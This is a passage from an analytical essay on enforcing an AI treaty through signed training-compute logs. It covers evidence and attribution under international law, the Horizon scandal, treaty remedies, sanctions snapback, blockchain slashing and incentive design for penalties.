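An accused government might cite national security and refuse to open its server records, and past judgments offer the accuser little help. In the Corfu case, Albania argued that the British squadron had come partly to spy on its coastal defences, and the International Court of Justice asked Britain for the ships' orders. Britain refused, citing naval secrecy, and its witnesses wouldn't answer questions about the orders. The Court did not hold this against Britain and judged the voyage by what the ships had done.

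Similarly, Serbia gave Bosnia minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and the Court declined to order the full text, noting that Bosnia had plenty of other evidence. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued in his dissent that the Court should have shifted the burden of proof to Serbia or drawn inferences more freely.

Drafters who want a refusal to count against the accused should therefore say so explicitly in the treaty. In the Pulp Mills case, Argentina argued that a river treaty's precautionary approach put part of the burden of proof on Uruguay, but the Court found nothing in the treaty to support that. A workable clause might state that if a party withholds records the treaty body has requested, a court may presume that the records would have contradicted the party's explanation. The clause should also let the party show the records to a few court experts in private,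 so that it can defend itself without giving up its secrets.

### Whose act is a signature?

Even if a court is sure that a laboratory signed both checkpoints, it still has to decide whether that was an act of the state. The usual rules come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but the Court treated the main rules on attribution as customary law in the Bosnian case. The commentary by the International Law Commission (2007) explains how they work, and for logs they would give roughly these results:

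| Who runs the log | Is its signature the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A government agency | Yes, at any level, even if the official exceeded his powers |
| A company with delegated public powers | Yes, when it is using those powers |
| A state-owned company | Not merely because of the ownership |
| A private laboratory | Only if the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct |

The first row includes provincial and local bodies, and a state can't exclude an agency by giving it some other status under its own law.

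In the second row, the answer depends on the task. The Commission gives the example of a private security firm that guards prisoners. The firm acts for the state when it detains or disciplines them, but presumably not when it buys uniforms. Keeping a log could be either kind of task. A laboratory that records its own jobs because the law requires it resembles a business keeping tax records, which is not generally regarded as an exercise of public power. A company that certifies other companies' jobs on the government's behalf looks much more like a public authority.

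A state's ownership of a company proves little because international law normally treats a company as separate from its shareholders. The tribunal that settled claims between Iran and the United States after 1979 did not attribute to Iran a seizure of property by its national oil company, because nobody had proved that Iran used its ownership to direct the seizure. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state when the government had used its control of the company to get a particular result.

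The last row would cause the most trouble, because the laboratories most likely to train a forbidden model are private. The accuser would have to link the government to the particular conduct at issue. When Nicaragua sued the United States over the contra rebels in the 1980s, the Court found that heavy funding and general influence did not make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations that involved those abuses. A war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser test of "overall control" to armed groups, but the Court refused to adopt it for state responsibility in the Bosnian case. Under the "effective control" test, a government could finance a laboratory, buy most of its output and place officials on its board, and still not be responsible for a false log.

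A government might make the act its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. Defending the laboratory in a speech would probably not be enough, but knowingly submitting the false history to a treaty body as the official record might be.

The treaty could avoid nearly all of these arguments with one clause stating that each key in the register belongs to a named party and that a valid signature under the key counts as that party's act, whoever runs the log. The 2001 Articles let treaties set special rules of this kind, which apply only between the members. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a good precedent, since it makes each state responsible for its national activities in space even when private companies carry them out. Assigning every key to one party would also settle who is responsible when a laboratory from one country trains its models on chips in another.

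Such a clause would cover only the signature. Whether the state is also responsible for the training run depends on what the treaty forbids. A private run might not breach a treaty that only forbids governments to train certain models. If the treaty instead requires each party to ensure that nobody trains them on its territory, the run itself is a breach, and it hardly matters whether the government controlled it.

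### Could theft or malfunction excuse a breach?

Under the 2001 Articles, a state can breach an obligation by accident, unless the obligation itself requires intent. If the treaty simply forbids signing conflicting checkpoints, a party that signs them because of a software fault has still breached it.

The state might plead force majeure. The *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) allow this excuse when an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, makes it materially impossible to comply. The arbitrators in the 1990 Rainbow Warrior case between New Zealand and France held that greater difficulty or expense is not enough. The state also loses the excuse if it helped to cause the situation or had accepted the risk.

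A software fault would rarely pass this test. Venafi could not have prevented the Amazon outage of 2017, but its own system then restored an old backup and signed a new checkpoint. Venafi could have avoided the conflict by signing nothing. An operator can always decline to sign, so it is hard to see how a fault could make compliance impossible. If the treaty also required daily checkpoints by a deadline, an outage might well excuse a missed checkpoint.

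Theft of a signing key is different, because the owner can't stop the thief from signing. Unless the treaty counts every signature under a registered key as the party's own, the state would hardly need an excuse, since a foreign thief's signature isn't its act. The accuser could complain only about poor security. If the treaty does include such a clause, the state has accepted the risk of theft and can't plead force majeure. Because the clause decides most theft cases, drafters should limit it to signatures made before the party reports the loss.

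If security was poor, a court would ask whether the state had exercised due diligence, meaning the care reasonably expected of a state in its position. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that Serbia had to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, though it did not have to succeed. The Court expected more of Serbia because of its strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. By that reasoning, a court would expect more from a government that runs its own log than from one that supervises a private laboratory. It would look at whether the key was in a secure device, who could reach it, and how quickly anyone reacted to the first warning.

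A log treaty could add a duty of care for keys and servers to its strict ban on conflicting checkpoints. This would let the court distinguish a careless state from an unlucky one.

### Presumptions in EU law

National and European lawmakers have already set rules for how far courts should trust digital signatures and records. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, which gives extra legal weight to services from "qualified" providers, who must pass an audit.

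The regulation distinguishes signatures, which are made by people, from seals, which are used by organisations. A qualified electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. For a qualified seal, a court must presume that the data are intact and come from the organisation named. A laboratory's signature on a checkpoint would count as a seal. A person must be able to keep a signature key under "sole control" with a high level of confidence, but the regulation requires only "control" of a seal key, which is realistic for an organisation where several employees can use it. The presumption therefore identifies the organisation, not the employee who used the key.

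In 2024, an amendment extended the scheme to electronic ledgers, which are sequences of records much like the logs in an AI treaty. A qualified ledger must make any later change to its data immediately detectable. Courts presume that a qualified ledger's records are intact and in a unique and accurate chronological order, but not that they are true.

Suppose a laboratory's log qualified as such a ledger and an accuser produced two conflicting checkpoints. The court would presume that each history's order was the only one, but they can't both be right. The inconsistency proof would therefore defeat the presumption for at least one history, and a sensible judge would stop applying it to either until the operator explained the conflict. The accuser needs the presumption that the seal came from the laboratory, and that one would survive.

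The regulation binds courts in the EU, not the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal. A log treaty could copy its method by giving a presumption of origin only to signatures made with keys held in audited devices. The presumption should be open to rebuttal, because an audit can't rule out later theft of the key.

### The Post Office Horizon cases

English law shows how much harm a presumption can do when the accused can't examine the machine. From 1999, British Post Office branches used Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) reports that more than 900 subpostmasters were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon.

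The courts were once more careful. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record had to show that nobody had misused the computer, that it had been working properly, and that any faults had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews English law, leaving an old common-law presumption that machines work. Baroness Chakrabarti recounted this history in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), from IALS, a legal research institute in London, quotes the Commission's 1997 statement that courts will presume "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission counted computers as mechanical instruments.

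In principle, a defendant could rebut this. EWI, a British institute for expert witnesses, explains that once someone shows that the software may have been faulty, the other side must prove that it worked. But subpostmasters had no access to Fujitsu's systems or error records, so they had little chance of producing the evidence needed to shift the burden.

The evidence came out mainly through a civil case brought jointly by more than 500 subpostmasters. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, holding that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with the system. Parliament quashed most of the other convictions with an act that took effect on 24 May 2024.

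The presumption still applies after the Horizon scandal. In January 2025, the UK government asked the public and the legal profession for views on changing it in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Ministers wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, not data that a device only records. In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, then withdrew the amendment, hoping for a government alternative. On 10 March, according to Hansard, peers discussed a plan to act through the rules of criminal procedure instead. One peer complained that it would leave in place "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". Lord Beamish added that the first conviction based on Capture, the Post Office's system before Horizon, was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

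### What Horizon means for a log dispute

Each side can verify the checkpoints' signatures and hashes on its own machines, so the mathematical part of the evidence doesn't depend on a presumption, like the English one, that the laboratory's computer worked. Subpostmasters, by contrast, had no way to recompute the balances that Horizon reported.

A court should start with no presumption that the log software was working. In the Horizon cases, a similar presumption made a dishonest subpostmaster seem the only explanation for a shortfall. An accuser could likewise argue that the log software presumably worked, so the second history must have been deliberate. Certificate logs have split by accident often enough to make that inference unsafe.

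The Post Office and its supplier controlled Horizon and accused subpostmasters who couldn't see inside it, but in a treaty dispute the accused usually runs the log and the accuser can't see inside. It would be unfair to make the accuser prove what went wrong inside the laboratory's servers, just as it was unfair to expect subpostmasters to prove what went wrong inside Horizon.

The rule in the old section 69 would apply to both sides, because it puts the burden on whoever relies on a computer record. If a laboratory cites its server records as evidence that a backup failed, it would have to show that nobody had tampered with them and that the server was recording properly. If an inspectorate cites its records to show when it received a checkpoint, it would have to do the same, and let the laboratory's experts examine the system. The accused would need that access most when the case against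 it rests on one rival's account of how a checkpoint arrived.

The main practical objection to section 69 is that computers are now everywhere, and prosecutors can't prove that every device behind every case works properly. This was one of the government's concerns in 2026, judging by Baroness Kidron's account of her meetings with the minister. The objection matters much less for a treaty with a few dozen logs, because the parties can agree in advance which records to keep and how to test the machines that produce them.

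## What remedies could follow?

The first remedy for conflicting checkpoints should be to repair the record, because a valid proof justifies that at once, whether the cause was a fault, a theft or a lie. Remedies that hurt the accused need more evidence, and the heaviest work only if other governments agree to apply them:

| Remedy | Evidence it should require |
|---|---|
| Disclosure of both histories, a recount of chips, a new log and key | A valid inconsistency proof |
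| Closer inspection for a fixed period | The same proof, with the cause still in doubt |
| Loss of treaty privileges | A refusal to cooperate or a missed deadline |
| Reparation | A breach by the state, and damage that it caused |
| Countermeasures by other states | A breach by the state that it hasn't put right |
| Suspension or termination of the treaty | A material breach, such as hidden forbidden training |
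| Referral to the UN Security Council | The same, plus a danger to international security |

Verification experts have long warned against waiting for a violation before choosing remedies. UNIDIR's *Arms control verification* (2010) argues that detection is not enough without clear and assured consequences. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied Germany's breaches of the Versailles Treaty, a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke a missile-defence treaty, and the weapons programmes of Iraq and North Korea. The threat of a response prevented none of these violations, and only the radar dispute ended peacefully with the violation corrected. Because they picked only cases with violations, their sample can't show how often deterrence works, but they sensibly advise governments to decide before signing which violations are likely and how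 they would respond to each.

### Repairing the record

Inspectors first need to find where the two histories diverge. If the operator opens both to them, they can start at the roots of the two hash trees and move down, each time following the leftmost pair of hashes that differ. With 5,000 entries in each history, this takes at most 13 steps. All earlier entries match, so the inspectors can concentrate on the entries from that point on.

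The next step is a physical recount, in which inspectors compare the chips in the building with the declared inventory and look at what the chips are running. They can check a random sample instead of every chip. If 2 per cent of a site's 10,000 chips were missing or swapped, a sample of 150 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

A recount shows which chips are there now, but not what they did in March. To find that out, inspectors need job records, power readings and saved models, and even then they may never learn some of what happened. Delay makes the past harder to reconstruct. Iran, for example, has kept IAEA inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. In September 2026 the agency told its members that it could not verify the status of those sites or their nuclear material, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran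 to UN Security Council* (2026).

The operator can then start a new log under a new key. Its first entry should contain the results of the recount and the roots of both old histories, so that nobody can later deny that either existed. Every inspectorate should sign the new log's first checkpoint. The old key stays in the treaty's register for checking old evidence, but is no longer valid for new entries.

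These measures should come first because a party can accept them without admitting anything. The operator should normally pay for the recount, since inspectors need it only because two conflicting histories were signed with the operator's key.

### Closer inspection and lost privileges

While the cause remains in doubt, inspectors could compare checkpoints daily, stay at the site and require notice of every large job. The treaty should end these measures after perhaps six months unless the council votes to extend them. Otherwise an honest operator that can't explain an old fault might remain under suspicion indefinitely.

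Taking away a party's vote or its council seat goes further, and there is one good precedent. In April 2021 the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, suspended Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. France had proposed this on behalf of 46 countries, over chemical attacks in 2017 and Syria's failure to declare its weapons. The vote was 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, the Oman Observer reported. According to Newsday, no member had received such a sanction before.

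L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension of those rights largely symbolic, and Bashar al-Assad's government never took the steps needed to end it. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared munitions in Syria. On 9 July the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus, with 67 countries sponsoring the decision, DW reported.

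Under the OPCW's 2021 decision, Syria's suspension would last until the director-general reported that Syria had completed every measure on a list from 2020. In *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025), the OPCW instead let its council decide whether to restore those rights on the basis of "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent. A log treaty could plan for partial compliance by returning privileges in stages, for example a council seat after the recount and the right to vote after six months of clean checkpoints.

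A suspended party must still carry out its duties, just as Syria had to keep accepting inspections while it was suspended. A log treaty also shouldn't take away the accused party's right to inspect its rivals, because a government that can no longer check on them has much less reason to stay in the treaty.

### Reparation and countermeasures

Under the 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, a state that commits a breach has to stop it and repair the damage. Repair can mean restoring the earlier situation, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an apology. For a split log, the recount and new log would mostly restore the earlier situation. Compensation could cover the inspectors' costs. A rival would have difficulty claiming more, because it would have to show how much money it lost from a hidden training run, and the Articles don't provide for punitive damages.

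Compensation may be harder to collect than to win. In December 1949 the International Court of Justice ordered Albania to pay Britain £843,947 for the Corfu Channel explosions. Albania paid nothing for decades, and the two governments settled in 1992 for $2 million.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally break international law, but which a state may take against another state to make it end a breach. The Articles set strict conditions:

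- The other state must actually have committed a breach.
- The injured state must first demand that it comply, and offer to negotiate. Urgent steps to protect the injured state's rights can come sooner.
- The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- It must end when the other state complies.

The first condition carries the most risk in a log dispute. The International Law Commission's commentary warns that a state acting on its own assessment does so at its own risk. If China took countermeasures over two conflicting checkpoints, and it later emerged that someone had signed one of them with a stolen key, China itself might be in breach. A prudent government would wait for the treaty body's finding on who signed them.

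Any party could probably respond, not only the one that received the false history. The Commission cites disarmament treaties as an example of obligations under which each party's restraint depends on the others', so one party's breach can injure all the others.

Training a forbidden model in return would be a bad countermeasure because it is hardly reversible. Even if the government deleted the model afterwards, its engineers would keep what they had learned. Withholding one's own checkpoints from the accused state would be reversible but would weaken the monitoring that everyone relies on. States may do better with retorsion, the legal term for responses that break no obligation. For example, a country that has never promised to sell AI chips to the accused state can stop selling them without having to prove a violation.

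### Suspending or ending the treaty

Article 60 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states suspend or end a treaty over a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision "essential to the accomplishment of the object or purpose of the treaty". The United States has never ratified the convention, but the International Court of Justice treats the main rules in Article 60 as customary law.

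In a treaty between two countries, the injured country may suspend or end the whole treaty. In a treaty with more parties, the others can end it or expel the violator by unanimous agreement. A party especially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as cheating on an arms treaty might, any of the other parties can suspend its obligations toward all parties.

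Whether a breach is material under the definition depends mostly on the importance of the provision, and little on how serious the violation was. A rule to keep one consistent log could well be essential to an AI treaty. On a literal reading, a restored backup that splits the log for three minutes might then be a material breach, and a government that wants to leave the treaty could use it as an excuse. The drafters can prevent this, because any special rules in the treaty override Article 60. They could specify that equivocation becomes a material breach only if the party refuses the recount, or if inspectors find that it hid forbidden training.

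A state also cannot end a treaty over a breach that has not yet happened. In May 1992, Hungary announced that it was ending a treaty with Czechoslovakia because the Czechoslovaks were preparing to divert the Danube. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had acted too early, since the breach occurred only when the water was diverted that October. Signs that a laboratory is preparing to hide something would likewise not be enough to justify ending an AI treaty.

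Suspending a treaty in response to a violation also removes the limits the suspension is supposed to defend. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States declared a material breach and suspended its own obligations, and the treaty ended that August. Neither country was then obliged to give up such missiles. An AI treaty might be even harder to suspend against one country alone, because a country that let its laboratories train a powerful model after suspending its obligations to China would also break its obligations to France.

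### The return of sanctions on Iran

The Security Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member, unless a permanent member vetoes them. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a way around the veto. Once a participant complained of serious non-performance, the old UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and members friendly to Iran could not use their own vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

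France, Germany and Britain used this "snapback" in August 2025, two months after the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. Their complaint was legally separate from the Board's finding because it concerned the 2015 deal. On 19 September, the Council failed to keep the sanctions lifted. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* records that a week later the Council voted nine to four, with two abstentions, against delaying their return. The UN Secretariat considers the sanctions back in force since 27 September 2025.

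Russia and China say that nobody validly triggered the mechanism. In June 2026 they forced a vote on whether the Security Council could discuss the subject, and lost (United Nations, *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*). But in September the committee that should oversee the sanctions still had no chair and no panel of experts (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). Later that month the two countries vetoed an American proposal, supported by eleven members, to extend the experts' mandate for a year (Euronews, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*, 2026).

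The IAEA's Board finally reported Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The remaining member couldn't vote because it was behind on its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Twenty years earlier, such a report had led to a series of sanctions. This time Russia and China voted against the report, and the Arms Control Association thinks action by the Council is unlikely.

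None of this has brought the inspectors back to the bombed sites. Iran's ambassador says that safe access is "materially impossible" after the American and Israeli strikes, and its president has offered inspections only as part of a wider agreement. The Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* reports that at the start of November, Iran rejected as inadequate the latest American response to its proposal for talks. Because of the wars of 2025 and 2026, it is impossible to say what the sanctions would have achieved alone.

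The snapback initially worked as designed, but every later step that needed a new decision gave Russia and China another chance to obstruct. Drafters who want automatic consequences in a log treaty should therefore set up the committee, its staff and its budget in advance, and let them continue unless a vote stops them.

### How blockchains punish conflicting signatures

Some blockchains already automatically penalize what amounts to equivocation. In Ethereum, computers called validators propose blocks of transactions and vote on them with signed messages. Each validator's owner deposits at least 32 ether, the network's currency. If a validator signs two different blocks for the same position, or two contradictory votes, anyone can submit the pair. The network's software checks the signatures, takes part of the deposit and expels the validator, regardless of intent. This is called slashing.

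A validator with 32 ether can lose money in three ways:

| Penalty | Amount in ether |
|---|---|
| Initial fine, 1/4,096 of the balance | about 0.008 |
| Missed duties during a 36-day wait to leave | up to about 0.08 |
| Correlation penalty | from almost nothing to 32 |

The first amount comes from Ethereum's *Electra*, the specification of a 2025 upgrade. The second comes from eth2book's *Slashing*, which assumes 500,000 validators and a network running normally. The third depends on how many other validators the network punishes at around the same time:

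```
penalty = min(B, 3 × S × B / T)

B = this validator's balance
S = balances slashed in the 18 days before and after
T = all balances in the network
```

Ethereum penalises validators more heavily when many are slashed together, so the penalty is small for an isolated mistake and ruinous for an attack large enough to threaten the network. If the slashed validators hold 1 per cent of all deposits, each loses 3 per cent of its balance, or 0.96 ether out of 32. If they hold a third, each loses its whole balance.

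Rated's *Slashing on Ethereum* shows that the initial fine rose in steps from 0.25 ether to 1 ether, then fell to the present 0.008. The Electra upgrade also raised the largest balance that counts for a single validator to 2,048 ether. One mistake by a validator with that balance would have cost 64 ether at the old rate, but costs half an ether at the new one. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) had proposed an initial fine that is fixed or grows more slowly than the balance, together with a correlation penalty that rises more steeply.

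The Cosmos Hub, the original chain of the Cosmos network, is harsher. It takes 5 per cent of a double-signing validator's stake, including money that other people have entrusted to the validator, and bars the validator permanently. It punishes a validator only once for all the double signing before the ban, because a misconfigured machine can sign hundreds of conflicting messages before anyone notices. A treaty should count incidents the same way, rather than penalise a party separately for each pair of conflicting checkpoints. Polkadot's *Offenses and Slashes* describes penalties on that network ranging from 0.01 to 100 per cent of the stake, depending on severity.

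Nearly everyone Ethereum has punished seems to have broken its rules by mistake. It had slashed 414 validators by February 2024, and Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking* attributes all of them to operational errors. The count had reached 525 by September 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*. The usual cause is an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps to keep one as a backup. On 10 September 2025 the network slashed one validator and, an hour and a half later, 39 more. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) traces both incidents to how operators had handled their keys.

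eth2book knows of one deliberate case, in which a validator attacked a service that passes finished blocks to validators. US prosecutors later alleged that the attackers had gained about $25 million. The initial fine at the time was 1 ether, worth less than $2,000. So the automatic penalty hit hundreds of careless operators and barely touched the one known thief.

These numbers support the evidence from certificate logs that double signing is usually an accident, at least where operators don't gain by cheating. They don't transfer directly to treaty logs. One mistake can add dozens of validators to the count, and nobody can be sure of every operator's motive.

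The correlation penalty also deserves some suspicion, because several logs of one country may split in the same month through either coordinated deception or a shared software fault. At Trust Asia, one misdirected test system split two logs. When logs split simultaneously, inspectors should look for a common cause and shouldn't raise the penalty until they have found it.

### Signatures that reveal the key

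Cryptographers have also designed signatures with a built-in penalty for equivocation. If someone signs two different messages for the same position, anyone who sees both can calculate the signer's private key. Bertram Poettering and Douglas Stebila proposed such a scheme in 2014, called double-authentication-preventing signatures.

A common type of signature, Schnorr's, shows how this can work. The signer has a private key x and picks a secret number k for each signature. A hash of the message and of a public value derived from k gives a number e, and the signature contains s = k + e·x. Normally k must be new each time. Suppose instead that the treaty makes the laboratory publish in advance the public value of k for every day of the year, and that inspectors reject signatures made with any other. Two different checkpoints for the same day then share one k:

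```
s₁ = k + e₁·x
s₂ = k + e₂·x

x = (s₁ − s₂) / (e₁ − e₂)
```

For example, suppose x = 17 and k = 30. If e₁ = 5 and e₂ = 8, the signatures contain 115 and 166. Their difference is 51, and dividing it by e₂ − e₁ = 3 gives the key, 17. Real schemes do the same arithmetic with very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a fixed prime, so one signature doesn't reveal the key.

In 2015 Tim Ruffing, Aniket Kate and Dominique Schröder turned this idea into a fine by making the exposed key unlock the signer's Bitcoin deposit. Poettering and Stebila suggested that a certificate company could resist a government order to issue a false certificate by pointing out that obeying would expose its key. A private laboratory might use the same argument if its government told it to keep a second log for foreign inspectors.

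The scheme has drawbacks for a treaty log. It needs numbered checkpoints, because two checkpoints of different sizes don't otherwise share a position. It also punishes accidents as severely as lies, since a server that restored an old backup and signed a second checkpoint for the day would expose the laboratory's key within minutes. The worst drawback is that exposing the key has the same effect as a deliberate leak, so a guilty operator could disown every checkpoint without a reliable date. Witness signatures would limit the damage, but inspectors who have them already have proof and gain little from the key.

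### Could a deposit or an automatic limit bind a state?

A government could place money with a neutral bank and lose some of it if the treaty body certified a conflict. The 1981 agreement that ended the hostage crisis between Iran and the United States is a precedent. It put $1 billion of Iran's frozen money into an account to pay successful American claimants, and Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid out as intended for years, but Iran stopped refilling it in 1992, and the claims tribunal ruled in 2000 that this broke the agreement. A deposit can secure payment up to the amount already in the bank, but it does little to make a state pay more.

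A deposit large enough to deter a state is far too large to forfeit on the proof of conflicting checkpoints alone, because that proof doesn't distinguish deception from careless engineering. Suppose, for illustration, that a government values a hidden training run at $10 billion and sees a 50 per cent chance of losing its deposit. The deposit would have to exceed $20 billion to deter it. If 40 honest logs each had a 1 in 200 chance of splitting by accident in a given year, one would split every five years on average. Forfeiting a $20 billion deposit each time would cost honest parties an average of $4 billion a year in total. Forfeiting only 1 per cent at first for an unexplained conflict would reduce that to $40 million.

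Automatic limits on computing are more promising because the treaty body can lift them. Permission to run jobs above a certain size could depend on a recent checkpoint with enough witness signatures. If checkpoints conflicted, the witnesses would stop signing and the permission would lapse. As with the snapback, the accused party's allies would need votes to restore the permission, and the limit would stay in place if they did nothing.

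A false alarm would still be expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips costs $4.8 million a day, or $48 million for a ten-day inspection. The limit should therefore apply only when both checkpoints are fully witnessed, as with an automatic full inspection, and it should stop new training runs without interrupting services that customers depend on. Unless the chips could not run without a valid permit, it would be only a legal limit, and a government that controls the building could ignore it, although inspectors might notice.

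### Fixed and graded penalties

An operator that discovers its own fault has to decide whether to report it. Let F be the penalty if somebody else finds the conflict, R the penalty if the operator reports it first, and q the chance that somebody else will find it. An operator that cares only about the penalty will report if:

```
R < q × F
```

If the penalty is the same whether the operator reports a conflict or someone else discovers it, the operator will keep quiet unless discovery is certain. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the chance of discovery is 40 per cent. The expected penalty is then 40 for staying silent and 100 for reporting. If the penalty for reporting were only 20, an honest operator would come forward. Comparing checkpoints frequently would also encourage reporting, because it raises the chance of discovery.

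The US Environmental Protection Agency uses this approach in its audit policy. A company that finds its own violation, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, but the agency may still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

The IAEA's Board has also been more lenient with countries that came forward. Libya revealed its secret nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 after talks with Britain and the United States. The Board found it in non-compliance the following March, but reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only" and commended its cooperation. South Korea disclosed undeclared enrichment experiments in 2004, and the Board expressed serious concern without making a formal finding. These decisions probably encouraged candour, but they also left the impression that allies of the West get better treatment.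 A treaty could reduce that impression by stating in advance how much disclosure will reduce the penalty.

A discount also rewards a party that cheats and then confesses to a "fault" just before inspectors compare checkpoints. Because q is close to 1 by then, the party saves almost the entire difference between F and R by confessing. The discount should therefore end at the deadline for reporting faults and apply only to the split log. If the recount uncovers a forbidden run, the party should lose what it gained, for instance by deleting the model and giving up as many chip-hours as the run used.

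Grading penalties by cooperation creates another difficulty. A party that has hidden a forbidden run will refuse inspectors if the penalty for refusing is lighter than the penalty for what they would find. Iran has been able to withhold access for more than a year and treat restoring it as something to negotiate over. The penalty for refusal would therefore have to be at least as heavy as the one for a hidden run, which is harsh on a government that is only protecting military secrets. Such a government should be able to choose a sealed copy of its records and a small panel of neutral experts instead. If it refuses that too, the other parties have good reason to apply the heavier penalty.
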